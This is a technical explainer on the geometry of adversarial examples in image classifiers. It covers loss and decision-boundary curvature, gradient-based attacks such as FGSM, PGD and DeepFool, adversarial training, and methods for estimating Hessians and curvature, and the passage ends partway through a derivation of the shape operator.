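# Curvature of the loss surface and decision boundary around adversarial examples in image classifiers

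## Image classifiers, adversarial examples and curvature

An image classifier is a program, today usually a neural network, that assigns a label such as "cat" or "truck" to an image based on its pixel values. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues showed that a tiny, deliberately chosen change to the pixels, often too faint for a person to see, can make such a network return a wrong label. They named the altered images adversarial examples. Some researchers look for a geometric explanation of these examples by studying how the network's error changes as an image is altered, and whether it rises in a straight line or along a curve.

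### From pixels to a loss

A colour image is a list of numbers, three for each pixel (red, green and blue). Each photograph in CIFAR-10, a standard research collection with ten classes, is 32 by 32 pixels, so it has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 numbers. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size for networks trained on the much larger ImageNet collection, has 150,528. If we treat each number as a coordinate, the image is a single point in a space with that many dimensions, and changing the image moves the point. Distance, direction and slope work in this space much as they do in three dimensions.

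The network converts the coordinates into one raw score per class, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by their sum. Logits of 2, 1 and 0 for cat, dog and truck become probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The cross-entropy loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to the correct class. In this example, the loss is 0.41 if the picture shows a cat and 2.41 if it shows a truck. Natural training adjusts the network's weights, the internal numbers that determine its output, until the average loss over unmodified training images is low.

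Between layers of weighted sums, a typical network applies the ReLU activation, max(0, z), which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. This makes the logits piecewise linear in the pixels. The space of images divides into many regions, and each logit is exactly linear inside a region, so it has no curvature there and bends only at the creases between regions. In their review *Optimism in the Face of Adversity*, Ortiz-Jiménez, Modas and colleagues (2020) note that a smooth function approximates the network well at a scale slightly coarser than the regions. The curvature of these networks therefore has to be defined at a particular scale.

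### Attacks and adversarial training

Two measures of the size of a change recur. The l2 norm is ordinary distance: square the change in every pixel value, add the squares and take the root. The l∞ norm is the largest change to any single value. If an attacker shifts all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by 8 units on the usual scale from 0 to 255, the change has an l∞ norm of 8 and an l2 norm of about 443. (Many papers rescale pixels to run from 0 to 1, and the same l∞ limit then appears as 8/255.)

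Whether a change to an image fools a classifier depends mostly on the direction of the change, and size alone explains little. On handwritten digits with pixel values between 0 and 1, Szegedy and colleagues brought a small network's accuracy to zero with adversarial changes of about 0.06 per pixel. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits hardly readable, but the network still labelled 51% of them correctly. An adversarial direction is one along which a short step raises the loss sharply or changes the label.

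Attackers usually find such directions with the gradient of the loss, ∇ℓ(x), whose components are the slopes of the loss along each pixel coordinate. It points in the direction in which the loss increases fastest. Three attacks are relevant below.

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) introduced the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which computes the gradient of the loss once and moves every pixel value by the same amount ε, up or down according to the sign of its slope: x + ε · sign(∇ℓ(x)). If the loss were exactly linear, no other change within the same l∞ limit could increase it more. In the paper's demonstration, an ε of 0.007, about the smallest step that an 8-bit image can record, changed the label an ImageNet network gave to an image.

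Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes several smaller steps of this kind, recomputing the gradient after each one and moving the image back within the l∞ limit whenever a step takes it outside. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) made PGD the standard test in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, starting it from a random point near the image.

*DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) searches for the smallest perturbation that changes an image's label, rather than the worst perturbation within a fixed limit. At each step, it replaces the logits with their linear approximations at the current point and moves to the nearest point where the approximation for the original class ties with another. It repeats this until the label changes. For one CIFAR-10 network, its perturbations averaged 2.3% of the image's l2 norm, against 12% for FGSM. The l2 comparison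 puts FGSM at a disadvantage, however, because FGSM works to an l∞ limit.

In adversarial training, the programmer attacks the current network at every stage of training and trains it on the resulting images. Goodfellow and colleagues gave clean and FGSM images equal weight, and the error rate under FGSM on handwritten digits fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. Mądry and colleagues framed the method as two opposing optimisations. The inner one searches for the change within the limit that raises the loss most, and the outer one adjusts the weights to lower that worst-case loss. For CIFAR-10 they ran the inner search with seven PGD steps of size 2 and a limit of 8. The resulting network labelled 87.3% of unmodified test images correctly and 45.8% under a 20-step attack. Their naturally trained network was more accurate on unmodified images, at 95.2%, but natural training leaves a network with almost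 no accuracy under attack at this limit.

### Slope and curvature in two dimensions

A gradient describes the loss at one point. How fast the gradient itself changes as one moves away is the business of second derivatives, and a loss with only two pixel values shows all the machinery. Let a and b be the changes to those values, and let

ℓ(a, b) = 2a + 0.5b + 4b².

At the original image, where a and b are zero, the gradient is (2, 0.5), so the loss is steeper along a than along b. The Hessian H is the square table of second derivatives, with one row and one column for each pixel value. Here its only nonzero entry is an 8, in b's row and column. The slope along a therefore stays at 2, while the slope along b starts at 0.5 and grows by 8 for every unit of distance.

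For any direction v of length 1, the directional curvature is vᵀHv, the second derivative of the loss along v. In the example, it equals 8 times the square of v's component along b. An eigenvector of H is a direction that H only scales. The scaling factor is the eigenvalue, which is also the directional curvature along that eigenvector. The example has eigenvalues 0 (along a) and 8 (along b). Since a Hessian is symmetric, it has a full set of eigenvectors at right angles to one another, and the curvature in any other direction is a weighted average of their eigenvalues. No direction therefore has greater curvature than the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue. Along an eigenvector with a negative eigenvalue, the slope decreases with distance.

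Slope and curvature combine in the second-order approximation to the loss after a small change r:

ℓ(x + r) ≈ ℓ(x) + ∇ℓ(x)ᵀr + ½ rᵀHr.

Suppose now that the classifier changes its label once the loss has risen by 2. Four directions give the following.

| Direction (a, b) | Slope at the image | Directional curvature | Rise after a step of 0.1 | Distance to a rise of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), the steep axis | 2.00 | 0 | 0.20 | 1.000 |
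| (0, 1), the curved axis | 0.50 | 8.00 | 0.09 | 0.647 |
| (0.97, 0.24), the gradient | 2.06 | 0.47 | 0.21 | 0.881 |
| (0.6, 0.8), a compromise | 1.60 | 5.12 | 0.19 | 0.625 |

Over a step of 0.1, curvature hardly matters, and the gradient is the best direction to follow. For a loss increase of 2, the gradient no longer gives the shortest path. The curved axis has a quarter of the steep axis's slope but reaches that increase in about two-thirds of the distance. The compromise direction between the two axes requires even less distance, with slope and curvature each contributing half of the increase. An attacker who measured the gradient once and followed it would need a distance of 0.881 and would overestimate the image's robustness. Whether real networks resemble this example depends on how large their slopes and curvatures are at the distances where attacks operate.

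### Three objects that the literature calls curved

The function in the example is a loss over images. Its second derivatives form the input Hessian, which has 3,072 rows and 3,072 eigenvalues for a CIFAR-10 image. The curvature profile of the loss at that image is the list of these eigenvalues sorted by size.

The decision boundary is distinct from the loss surface. Let F be the logit of the correct class minus the highest of the other logits. The label is right where F is positive, and the boundary is the set of images where F is zero. This surface has one dimension fewer than the space of images, and its bending is described by its principal curvatures, the extreme bending rates along perpendicular directions within it. The loss can be curved where the boundary is flat. For example, if there are two classes and F is linear in the pixels, F = w·x + c, the boundary is flat but the cross-entropy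 loss, ln(1 + e^(−F)), is curved. At the boundary, the loss's directional curvature along w is a quarter of the squared length of w. Some papers nevertheless treat the two curvatures as the same. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (2026) approximates the curvature of the boundary by the largest eigenvalue of the input Hessian, because calculating it directly takes too much computation. For the linear classifier, this approximation would give a nonzero curvature even though the boundary is flat.

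Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues point out that how easily an attacker can fool a classifier at a given image depends on the image's distance to the decision boundary, whatever the boundary's shape, so a curved boundary does not by itself make an image vulnerable. They also note that researchers have observed the link between curved and adversarial directions in neural networks, but that no general law underlies it.

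The loss can also be studied as a function of the weights, with the images held fixed. The long literature on "flat minima" in this sense is mostly about how well networks perform on new data. *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (2026) explains that curvature over weights depends on how the network is parameterized. In a ReLU network, for example, one can multiply the weights and offsets that feed one layer by 10 and divide the weights leaving it by 10. Every output and the input Hessian stay the same, but the second derivatives with respect to the enlarged weights shrink by a factor of 100, and those with respect to the reduced weights grow by the same factor.

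*Interpreting Adversarial Robustness* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2018) compares the loss plotted over weights with the loss plotted over images, using two networks of the same design that were both about 90% accurate on CIFAR-10. Under attacks with an l∞ limit of 8, accuracy was 0.0% for the naturally trained network and 44.71% for the adversarially trained one. The two losses looked alike over weights, both wide and flat, but over images the naturally trained network's loss had a narrow, sharp-bottomed valley around the image, while the adversarially trained network's valley was broad. The plots are two-dimensional slices of very high-dimensional spaces for a single pair of networks, so they illustrate the distinction but are weak evidence for a general rule.

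Curvature over the weights and curvature over the inputs are somewhat related. *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization* (2026) uses a theorem that the first bounds the second, for a squared-error loss and an approximate Hessian. Walter, Adilova and colleagues (2026), in *When Flatness Does (Not) Guarantee Adversarial Robustness*, prove that flatness over the weights implies robustness locally but not globally. Readers still have to check which Hessian a paper means. *Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness* (2026) uses the Hessian over the weights, while *Safety-Efficacy Trade Off* (2026), which studies data poisoning, uses the Hessian over the 3,072 pixel values.

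### Does the surface bend where attacks succeed?

The rest of this account is about whether the loss surface or the decision boundary curves along adversarial directions, and whether adversarial training reduces this curvature.

Goodfellow and colleagues gave an early reason to doubt that adversarial examples require curvature. Consider a single weighted sum of n pixel values whose weights have an average magnitude m. If an attacker changes each pixel by ε in the direction that increases the sum, the sum grows by εmn. With ε at 8/255 and m at 0.01, that is about 1 for a CIFAR-10 image and about 47 for a 224 by 224 one. Many invisible changes can therefore add up to a large one without any curvature. On this view, networks are vulnerable because they are too linear. The success of FGSM, which relies on a linear approximation, supported this view.

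Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion, that adversarial training makes the loss more linear around images and that this linearity protects the network. The two views conflict less than they seem to, because a linear loss can be steep or shallow. If it is steep, the network is easy to attack, as the linear explanation requires. With a shallow slope, an attack needs a larger perturbation, and adding upward curvature reduces the size needed.

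Early evidence suggested that naturally trained networks are not simply linear. Mądry and colleagues found adversarial perturbations that pointed against the gradient at the original image, where a linear loss would have fallen, but they do not report how often this happened. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) computed exactly where chosen lines cross the boundaries between a ReLU network's linear regions. Images and their FGSM versions lay in different regions, and the FGSM direction crossed significantly more boundaries than a random direction did. The paper presents this as a refutation of the linear explanation, but the evidence does not go that far. The gradient may barely change at each boundary, so testing the explanation requires measuring how much the gradient changes between points rather than counting boundaries.

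## How the curvature of the loss is measured along a direction

Finding out whether the loss bends along an adversarial direction requires second derivatives with respect to the input. The full matrix of these, the input Hessian, has about 9.4 million entries (3,072 × 3,072) for a CIFAR-10 image and about 22.7 billion for a 224 × 224 colour image. Researchers can answer most questions about curvature without computing the full Hessian. They need only its products with a few chosen directions, which they can compute from gradients.

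### Differentiating twice

The slope of the loss ℓ along a fixed direction v is s(x) = ∇ℓ(x)ᵀv. Like the loss, s is a single number for each image, so the software that computes the gradient of the loss can also compute the gradient of s. The i-th component of that gradient is the sum over j of (∂²ℓ/∂xᵢ∂xⱼ)vⱼ, so this computation gives the Hessian-vector product Hv, exact up to rounding. The dot product of v and Hv is the directional curvature vᵀHv.

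The two-pixel loss from the previous section, ℓ(a, b) = 2a + 0.5b + 4b², has the gradient (2, 0.5 + 8b). Along the compromise direction v = (0.6, 0.8), the slope is s = 1.6 + 6.4b. The gradient of s is Hv = (0, 6.4), and its dot product with v is vᵀHv = 0.8 × 6.4 = 5.12, the value in the earlier table.

### Comparing two gradients

The alternative is to compute the ordinary gradient at the image and again a short way off, and to divide the difference by the step:

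Hz ≈ [∇ℓ(x + hz) − ∇ℓ(x)] / h.

For the two-pixel loss, this gives the exact answer for any h, because the Hessian is the same everywhere. For other smooth losses, it gives the Hessian averaged over the segment from x to x + hz, multiplied by z. If z has length 1, taking the dot product of the result with z gives the average rate at which the slope along z changes over the distance h.

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues compute their curvature profiles with this formula and keep h finite. They argue that an attacker moves the image a finite distance, so the useful quantity is how much the gradient varies over a neighbourhood. A very small h might pick up variations too local to matter.

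### From products to eigenvalues

Power iteration finds the eigenvalue of H with the largest absolute size. It starts with a random direction, multiplies it by H, rescales the result to length 1 and repeats. Each multiplication scales the component along every eigenvector by that eigenvector's eigenvalue, so the component with the largest eigenvalue in absolute size comes to dominate. With eigenvalues of 8 and 4 and equal starting components, the second component is 1/1,024 of the first after ten rounds. The curvature along the final vector equals the eigenvalue, including its sign. Removing the component along the first eigenvector at every round gives the next eigenvalue. Yao, Gholami and colleagues (2018), in *Hessian-based Analysis of Large Batch Training and Robustness to Adversaries*, combined power iteration with exact Hessian-vector products and stopped at a relative error of 0.0001.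 They calculated the leading eigenvalue of the input Hessian separately for each image.

Power iteration fails when the two eigenvalues largest in absolute value are equal and opposite. For example, if H has eigenvalues 8 and −8 along the two axes and the starting vector is (1, 1)/√2, the vector alternates forever between (1, 1)/√2 and (1, −1)/√2, and the curvature along it is always 0.

The Lanczos algorithm uses the same products but keeps the earlier vectors. It starts from a unit vector q₁, computes Hq₁ and records α₁ = q₁ᵀHq₁. Then it subtracts α₁q₁ from Hq₁, records the length of the remainder as β₁ and rescales the remainder to length 1 to get q₂. Each later round multiplies the newest vector by H and subtracts the components along the two most recent vectors. Because H is symmetric, the product has no component along the older ones. The α's on the diagonal and the β's beside it form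 a small matrix whose largest and smallest eigenvalues approximate those of H. In the example where power iteration fails, α₁ and α₂ are 0 and β₁ is 8, so this two-by-two matrix has eigenvalues of exactly 8 and −8. In large problems, rounding errors gradually make the vectors less perpendicular and produce duplicate eigenvalues, so well-written programs correct the vectors during the run. *Safety-Efficacy Trade Off* used Lanczos on a 110-layer network to test whether the top eigenvector of the input Hessian resembled the pattern that an attacker had planted in the training data.

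### Sums of eigenvalues from random probes

Sometimes a single number summarizing the overall curvature is enough. One such number is the trace of H, written tr(H), which is the sum of its diagonal entries and also the sum of its eigenvalues. Hutchinson's estimator approximates it by averaging vᵀHv over random probes v, whose entries are independently +1 or −1 with equal probability. This works because vᵀHv is the sum of Hᵢⱼvᵢvⱼ over all i and j, and vᵢvⱼ averages 0 when i and j differ and is always 1 when they are equal. The expected value of vᵀHv is therefore the sum of the diagonal entries, tr(H). Similarly, the expected value of ‖Hv‖² is tr(H²), the sum of the squared eigenvalues. Probes with independent standard Gaussian entries give the same expected values.

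Positive and negative eigenvalues can cancel in tr(H) but not in tr(H²). For example, if the eigenvalues are 8 and −8, tr(H) is 0 and tr(H²) is 128. Garg, Ravikumar and Roy (2023), in *Memorization Through the Lens of Curvature of Loss Function Around Samples*, chose tr(H²) to measure the size of the curvature regardless of its sign. Ravikumar, Soufleri and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling Privacy, Memorization, and Input Curvature Links*, built a theory on that work but defined curvature as the sum of the absolute eigenvalues and wrote it as tr(H). That sum equals tr(H) only if H has no negative eigenvalues.

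Estimates from only a few probes are noisy. If one eigenvalue dominates and its eigenvector is spread over many pixels, a single-probe estimate of either trace has a standard deviation of about 1.4 times its mean. Averaging 10 probes reduces this to about 45%, and 100 probes to 14%. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues used 100 Gaussian probes to track tr(H²) during training. Garg and colleagues used 10 sign probes but averaged over every round of training, which removes much of the noise from a ranking of images. Ten probes on a single finished network would not be enough to compare two individual images reliably.

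### The exact Hessian of a ReLU classifier

Inside each linear region of a ReLU network, the second derivatives of the logits are zero. The loss still has curvature there because it applies softmax and a logarithm to the logits, and both functions are nonlinear.

Let z be the K logits, p the K softmax probabilities and J the matrix whose k-th row is the gradient of logit k with respect to the pixels. The cross-entropy loss is ln(Σ e^(zₖ)) minus the correct class's logit. Its first derivative with respect to zₖ is pₖ − yₖ, where yₖ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. Its second derivatives with respect to the logits form the matrix diag(p) − ppᵀ, which has pₖ(1 − pₖ) on the diagonal and −pⱼpₖ elsewhere. The chain rule then gives

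H = Jᵀ(diag(p) − ppᵀ)J + Σₖ (pₖ − yₖ)∇²zₖ.

The first term is the Gauss-Newton form. The second contains the curvature of the logits, which is zero inside every region of a ReLU network. *Beyond Folklore* (2019) stresses that the Gauss-Newton form is then exact, while *Smoothed Geometry for Robust Attribution* (2020) describes the same formula as an approximation. The formula is exact within a region, but it only approximates the loss over a distance that crosses creases, and the approximation can be poor.

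To see what the formula measures, let u = Jv be the list of slopes of the K logits along v. Then

vᵀHv = Σ pₖuₖ² − (Σ pₖuₖ)².

This is the variance of the logits' slopes, weighted by the class probabilities. (*On Task Vectors and Gradients* (2025) uses the same identity for the Hessian over the weights.) In the cat, dog and truck example, the probabilities are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If the three logits have slopes of −1, 1 and 0 along v, the directional curvature is 0.73, even though each logit is linear along v. Doubling all three slopes while keeping the probabilities the same would quadruple the curvature.

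A variance is never negative, so H has no negative eigenvalues. The variance is zero when all K slopes are equal, since adding the same amount to every logit does not change the probabilities. The all-ones vector is therefore an eigenvector of diag(p) − ppᵀ with eigenvalue 0. The rank of this matrix, the number of its nonzero eigenvalues, is K − 1, and multiplying by J on both sides cannot raise it. CIFAR-10 has ten classes, so at most nine of the 3,072 eigenvalues of H at an image can be nonzero.

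Yao and colleagues proved nearly the same result. Their Theorem 1 states that, for networks of ReLU, convolutional, fully connected and batch-normalisation layers, the Hessian has no negative eigenvalues almost everywhere. In Proposition 2 they describe the Hessian as "almost a rank c matrix" for c classes, and in the appendix they prove that its rank is "at most" c. The rank is at most c − 1, because each row of diag(p) − ppᵀ sums to zero, as they note in the proof. They also warn that the loss need not be convex. It can bend downwards at a crease, as −max(0, x) does at zero, even though its second derivative is zero on both sides.

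The exact Hessian of a ReLU classifier therefore contains no information about how the logits' gradients change from one linear region to the next. Automatic differentiation has the same limitation, because it sets the ReLU's second derivative to zero and so returns the Gauss-Newton form. If a published curvature profile of such a network has negative eigenvalues, or many more than K − 1 eigenvalues that clearly differ from zero, it must reflect a change in the gradient over a finite distance.

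The argument does not apply to classifiers with smooth activations. According to *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization*, vision transformers use a smooth activation called GELU by default. Their logits can have nonzero second derivatives of either sign, so a negative eigenvalue may be exact. A researcher can also smooth a ReLU network. In *Efficient Training of Low-Curvature Neural Networks*, Srinivas, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2022) replaced the ReLU in their baseline with softplus, ln(1 + e^(βz))/β, and set β to 1,000, which kept the network close to a ReLU network but gave it a well-defined Hessian. The value of β sets the width of the smoothed region. At β = 1,000, a crease where the slope rises by 2 becomes a smooth bend whose second derivative peaks at 500 and falls below 0.1 within a distance of 0.01, so the exact second derivative is still close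 to zero at most points near the crease.

### What a finite step measures

Suppose that the loss along some direction has slope 1 at the image and slope 3 beyond a crease at distance 0.5. The exact second derivative at the image is 0. The finite-difference readings depend on the step:

- with h = 0.1, both slopes are 1 and the reading is 0;
- with h = 1, the slope has risen from 1 to 3 and the reading is 2;
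- with h = 2, the same rise is spread over twice the distance and the reading is 1.

The measured curvature is highest, nearly 4, when the step h ends just past the crease, and it falls as 2/h for longer steps. Each of these values is correct but useful only near its own scale. The true rise in the loss over a distance of 2 is 0.5 × 1 + 1.5 × 3 = 5. The second-order approximation predicts a rise of 2 with the exact curvature, 6 with the curvature measured at h = 1, and 4 with the curvature measured at h = 2. Even h = 2, which matches the distance, gives the wrong rise because the formula compares the slopes at the two ends and ignores where between them the slope changed.

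The measured curvature is steadier when the surface has many small creases. If the slope rises by 0.02 at a crease every 0.01 of distance, steps of 0.1 and 1 both give a curvature of about 2, while a step of 0.001 gives 0 nine times out of ten and 20 the tenth time. Researchers can therefore learn more by measuring at several values of h than at one. If the measured curvature stays about the same over a range of h, the surface behaves like a smooth one over those distances, but if it changes steadily with h, there is no single curvature to report.

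Very small steps also make rounding error a problem. Single-precision gradients have about seven significant digits, so the difference between two nearly equal gradients is little more than rounding error, and dividing by the step size h magnifies it. At h = 10⁻⁶, the resulting error can reach a tenth of the gradient's length.

Published values of h are hard to compare because the distance moved is h times the length of the probe, and because pixel scales differ. The table below converts two CIFAR-10 values to the 0–255 pixel scale.

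| Use | Probe | Stated h | Change per pixel value | l2 length of the step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, training penalty | signs of the gradient, scaled to length 1 | 1.5 | 0.027 | 1.5 |
| Garg and colleagues, memorisation score | random signs, length 55 | 0.001, for pixels from 0 to 1 | 0.26 | 14 |
| Attack at an l∞ limit of 8 | n/a | n/a | 8 | 443 |

Both steps are far shorter than the attack. This is odd for Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, who chose a finite h to measure larger-scale variation. They state that pixel values run from 0 to 255. If their network received values from 0 to 1 instead, the same h would change each value by 6.9 units, close to the attack limit, so anyone repeating the work should check the scale first. They also give h for training but not for the curvature profiles they measured. Garg and colleagues tried values between 0.0001 and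 0.01 and kept the one whose scores agreed best with independent estimates of which images a network had memorised. That is a sensible way to choose a step for finding memorised images, but it gives no reason to expect the step to suit adversarial examples.

Both groups also omit the division by h² from the squared gradient difference. One does so because a constant factor does not change a ranking, and the other because the factor can be absorbed into the weight of the training penalty. Their raw numbers are therefore comparable only between measurements that use the same step h.

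### Why the finite-difference operator is not a matrix

The finite-difference result is D(z) = [∇ℓ(x + hz) − ∇ℓ(x)]/h. D is not a fixed symmetric matrix, which power iteration and Lanczos require.

If D(z) were a matrix times z, doubling z would double D(z), and reversing z would reverse its sign. In the example with one crease and h = 1, D(z) is 2. Doubling z moves the second point to distance 2, where the slope is still 3, so D(2z) is also 2, not 4. Reversing z moves the second point away from the crease, so D(−z) is 0, not −2. Power iteration on this loss would give a curvature of 2 or 0, depending on the direction of the starting vector.

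The gradient changes produced by finite steps also need not be symmetric. If they came from a symmetric matrix, a step along a would change the b-slope by the same amount as an equal step along b changes the a-slope. Suppose ℓ(a, b) = max(0, 4a + 2b − 3), with steps of length h = 1 from the origin. The step along a crosses the crease at 4a + 2b = 3, since 4 exceeds 3. The gradient changes from (0, 0) to (4, 2), so the b-slope changes by 2. The step along b does not reach the crease, since 2 is less than 3, so the a-slope does not change.

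A researcher can force the results into a symmetric matrix by taking one step along each pixel axis and averaging the resulting table with its transpose. The eigenvalues of this matrix combine steps along single pixels, and no attack moves in that way. The central difference, [∇ℓ(x + hz) − ∇ℓ(x − hz)]/2h, makes D(−z) equal to −D(z) and is more accurate on smooth functions, but it averages the change on the attack's side of x with the change on the opposite side. For a single adversarial direction, it is safer to report zᵀD(z) together with h, where z is a unit vector pointing along the attack. This quantity is the change in slope per unit of distance, and it requires no assumption about a matrix.

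### How confidence distorts raw curvature

A second distortion comes from the loss function and affects even the simplest classifier. Take the linear two-class model from the previous section and write m for its margin, w·x + c. The probability of the correct class is σ(m) = 1/(1 + e^(−m)). The slope of the loss along w has the size (1 − σ(m))‖w‖, and its curvature along w is

σ(m)(1 − σ(m))‖w‖².

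At m = 10 the curvature is 0.000045‖w‖², about 5,500 times smaller than the 0.25‖w‖² at the boundary, where m = 0. The model is the same linear function in both places, and only the probability it assigns to the label differs. The effect is similar with more classes, because every entry of diag(p) − ppᵀ shrinks towards zero as one probability approaches 1.

Garg and colleagues observed this while training on CIFAR-100, a collection like CIFAR-10 but with 100 classes. The average curvature at training images rose until the network began to overfit and then fell, while at validation images it kept rising. To explain the fall, they trained a small network on a two-dimensional problem with 15 training points per class. Once the network classified every point correctly, further training mainly pushed the logits apart. Little changed in input space, but the softmax saturated and the measured curvature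 dropped.

Raw curvature can greatly overstate differences in vulnerability, as results from Yao and colleagues show. One of their small CIFAR-10 networks labelled all its training images and 77.7% of the test images correctly. The leading eigenvalue of the input Hessian was 2.69 on training images and 200.7 on test images, a 75-fold difference. Under FGSM with a limit of 0.02, accuracy fell to 48.1% on training images and 30.4% on test images, so the network kept 48% and 39% of its correct answers, respectively.

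### Normalised curvature

Srinivas and colleagues raise a related objection to the raw Hessian. Robust networks tend to have small gradients, and multiplying a function by a small constant shrinks its Hessian and its gradient alike. A smaller Hessian therefore does not prove that a robust network is more nearly linear. Their remedy is to divide one by the other:

C(x) = ‖H‖₂ / (‖∇ℓ(x)‖₂ + ε),

where ‖H‖₂ is the largest absolute eigenvalue and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Multiplying the loss by any positive factor leaves C unchanged, apart from the effect of ε.

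The ratio C bounds the error of the linear approximation. If the loss is quadratic near the image, the error for a change r, divided by ‖∇ℓ‖‖r‖, is at most ½C‖r‖. (The paper prints the bound without ‖r‖ in the denominator, but Taylor's theorem requires it.) For the two-pixel loss, C is 8/2.06, or 3.9. A step of 0.1 along the curved axis raises the loss by 0.09, where the linear approximation gives 0.05. The error of 0.04, divided by 2.06 × 0.1, is 0.19, which equals the bound. If the loss is not quadratic, Srinivas and colleagues prove that the gradient grows by at most a factor of e^(rC) over a distance r, where C is the maximum over the neighbourhood.

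Normalising removes most of the confidence effect for correctly labelled images. In the linear model, the factor 1 − σ(m) appears in both the curvature and the slope and cancels, which leaves C = σ(m)‖w‖. Between m = 0 and m = 10, C only doubles, where the raw curvature fell by a factor of 5,500. This probably explains a result that Srinivas and colleagues leave open. For a standard network, the relative difference between test and training images was 12.28 for the Hessian norm and 0.025 for normalised curvature. (Their formula divides by the test value, which could not give 12.28 when the test value is the larger one. They presumably divided by the training value, so the test norm was about 13 times as large.)

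The cancellation is less complete in the figures from Yao and colleagues, where dividing the average leading eigenvalue by the average gradient length gives about 54 for training images and 10 for test images. These ratios are rough, because a ratio of averages only crudely approximates an average of ratios and the training gradient of 0.05 is heavily rounded. Misclassified test images may also lower the test ratio, because in the linear model C falls towards zero when the network is confidently wrong. When the network is so confident in the correct class that the gradient is no larger than ε, the constant ε determines the result.

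Normalised curvature also depends on the scale of the logits. Multiply w and c by 10 in the linear model. Every label and every distance to the boundary stays the same, so an attacker needs exactly the same change to the image as before. The measurements for an image at distance 1 from the boundary nevertheless change a great deal, and in different directions:

| Quantity | ‖w‖ = 1, m = 1 | ‖w‖ = 10, m = 10 |
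|---|---|---|
| Distance to the boundary | 1 | 1 |
| Exact curvature along w | 0.20 | 0.0045 |
| Finite-difference reading over the full distance to the boundary | 0.23 | 5.0 |
| Normalised curvature | 0.73 | 10.0 |

The exact curvature falls by a factor of 43, while the normalised curvature rises by a factor of nearly 14. The finite-difference estimate rises even more, because the longer step leaves the saturated part of the loss. Differences in confidence between two networks therefore affect any comparison using these measures, unless the researcher first brings their logits to a common scale.

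Normalised curvature does not solve the other measurement problems. It uses the largest eigenvalue, whose eigenvector need not be an adversarial direction. It still omits the curvature that the exact Hessian of a ReLU network lacks. It also depends on units, since changing the pixel scale from 0–1 to 0–255 divides it by 255 (and the raw curvature by 255²). It deliberately discards the slope, so a steep, nearly linear loss and a shallow one can have the same normalised curvature.

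## How the curvature of the decision boundary is measured

Unlike the loss-based measures, the curvature of the decision boundary depends only on the boundary's shape, so confidence and the scale of the logits do not affect it. It is harder to measure because a researcher must first find a point on the boundary and then separate the curvature of the boundary from the curvature of the function that defines it. Published formulas handle the second step differently, and a recent paper argues that the earlier ones are wrong.

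Researchers usually study the boundary between two classes at a time. Let i be the correct class of an image x, let j be a competing class, and let F = fᵢ − fⱼ be the difference between their logits, which is zero on the boundary between them. One reason to work with pairs is that the boundaries with two competing classes can meet at a corner with infinite curvature, even if the classifier is linear (Moosavi Dezfooli, 2019, *Geometry of adversarial robustness of deep networks*).

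### Bending along one direction

At a boundary point z, the gradient ∇F(z) is perpendicular to the boundary and points to the side where F is positive, which is the image's side. A direction v is tangent to the boundary if ∇F(z)ᵀv = 0. To measure the bending along v, one slices the boundary with the plane that contains both ∇F(z) and v. The slice is a curve, and the size of its curvature at z is 1 divided by the radius of the circle that fits it best there. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2017), in *Classification regions of deep neural networks*, write this normal curvature as

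κ(z, v) = vᵀH_F v / (‖v‖² ‖∇F(z)‖),

where H_F is the matrix of second derivatives of F with respect to the pixels.

The formula follows from differentiating F twice along the curve. Suppose a point moves along the curve at speed 1, with velocity v and acceleration a. F stays at zero, so its first and second derivatives along the curve are zero, which gives ∇Fᵀv = 0 and vᵀH_F v + ∇Fᵀa = 0. The second equation gives the component of a along ∇F as −vᵀH_F v/‖∇F‖, which is −κ. The curve therefore turns away from the image's side if κ is positive and towards it if κ is negative.

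Like normalised curvature, κ does not change when F is multiplied by a positive constant, but it does depend on the pixel scale.

### The sign, and how tightly a boundary can wrap

To see what the sign of κ means, suppose the correct class fills a ball of radius R around the origin and the image lies inside it, with F = R² − ‖z‖². On the boundary, ∇F = −2z has length 2R and H_F is −2 times the identity matrix I, so κ = −2/(2R) = −1/R in every tangent direction. Negative curvature therefore means that the boundary curves around the image. If the correct class fills the space outside the ball instead, F changes sign, κ is +1/R, and the boundary bulges towards the image.

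Negative curvature has a limit at z, the boundary point closest to the image. If z is at distance d, the ball of radius d around the image lies within the correct class and touches the boundary at z. After a short step t from z along a tangent direction with curvature κ, the squared distance from the image to the boundary is approximately d² + t²(1 + κd). This cannot be less than d², so κ ≥ −1/d. A boundary that wrapped around the image more tightly would cut into the ball. Positive curvature has no such limit, since a spike pointing at the image can be arbitrarily sharp.

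The limit provides a check on the measurements, because if a supposed closest point has a curvature below −1/d, the search has missed a closer one. It also complicates comparisons between networks, because the lowest possible curvature depends on the distance to the boundary. It is −10 at a distance of 0.1 and −1 at a distance of 1. Training that pushes the boundary away from the images therefore rules out the most negative curvatures at the closest points, regardless of how else it changes the boundary's shape.

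### Principal curvatures and the shape operator

For an image with n pixel values, the boundary has n − 1 mutually perpendicular tangent directions at each point. The first principal direction is the tangent direction with the largest κ, the second has the largest κ among those perpendicular to the first, and so on. The values of κ along the principal directions are the principal curvatures.

The shape operator gives all of them at once. It takes a tangent direction v and returns the rate at which the unit normal, ∇F/‖∇F‖, turns as one moves along v. With the sign used here, it is

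s(v) = P H_F v / ‖∇F‖, where P = I − ∇F∇Fᵀ/‖∇F‖².

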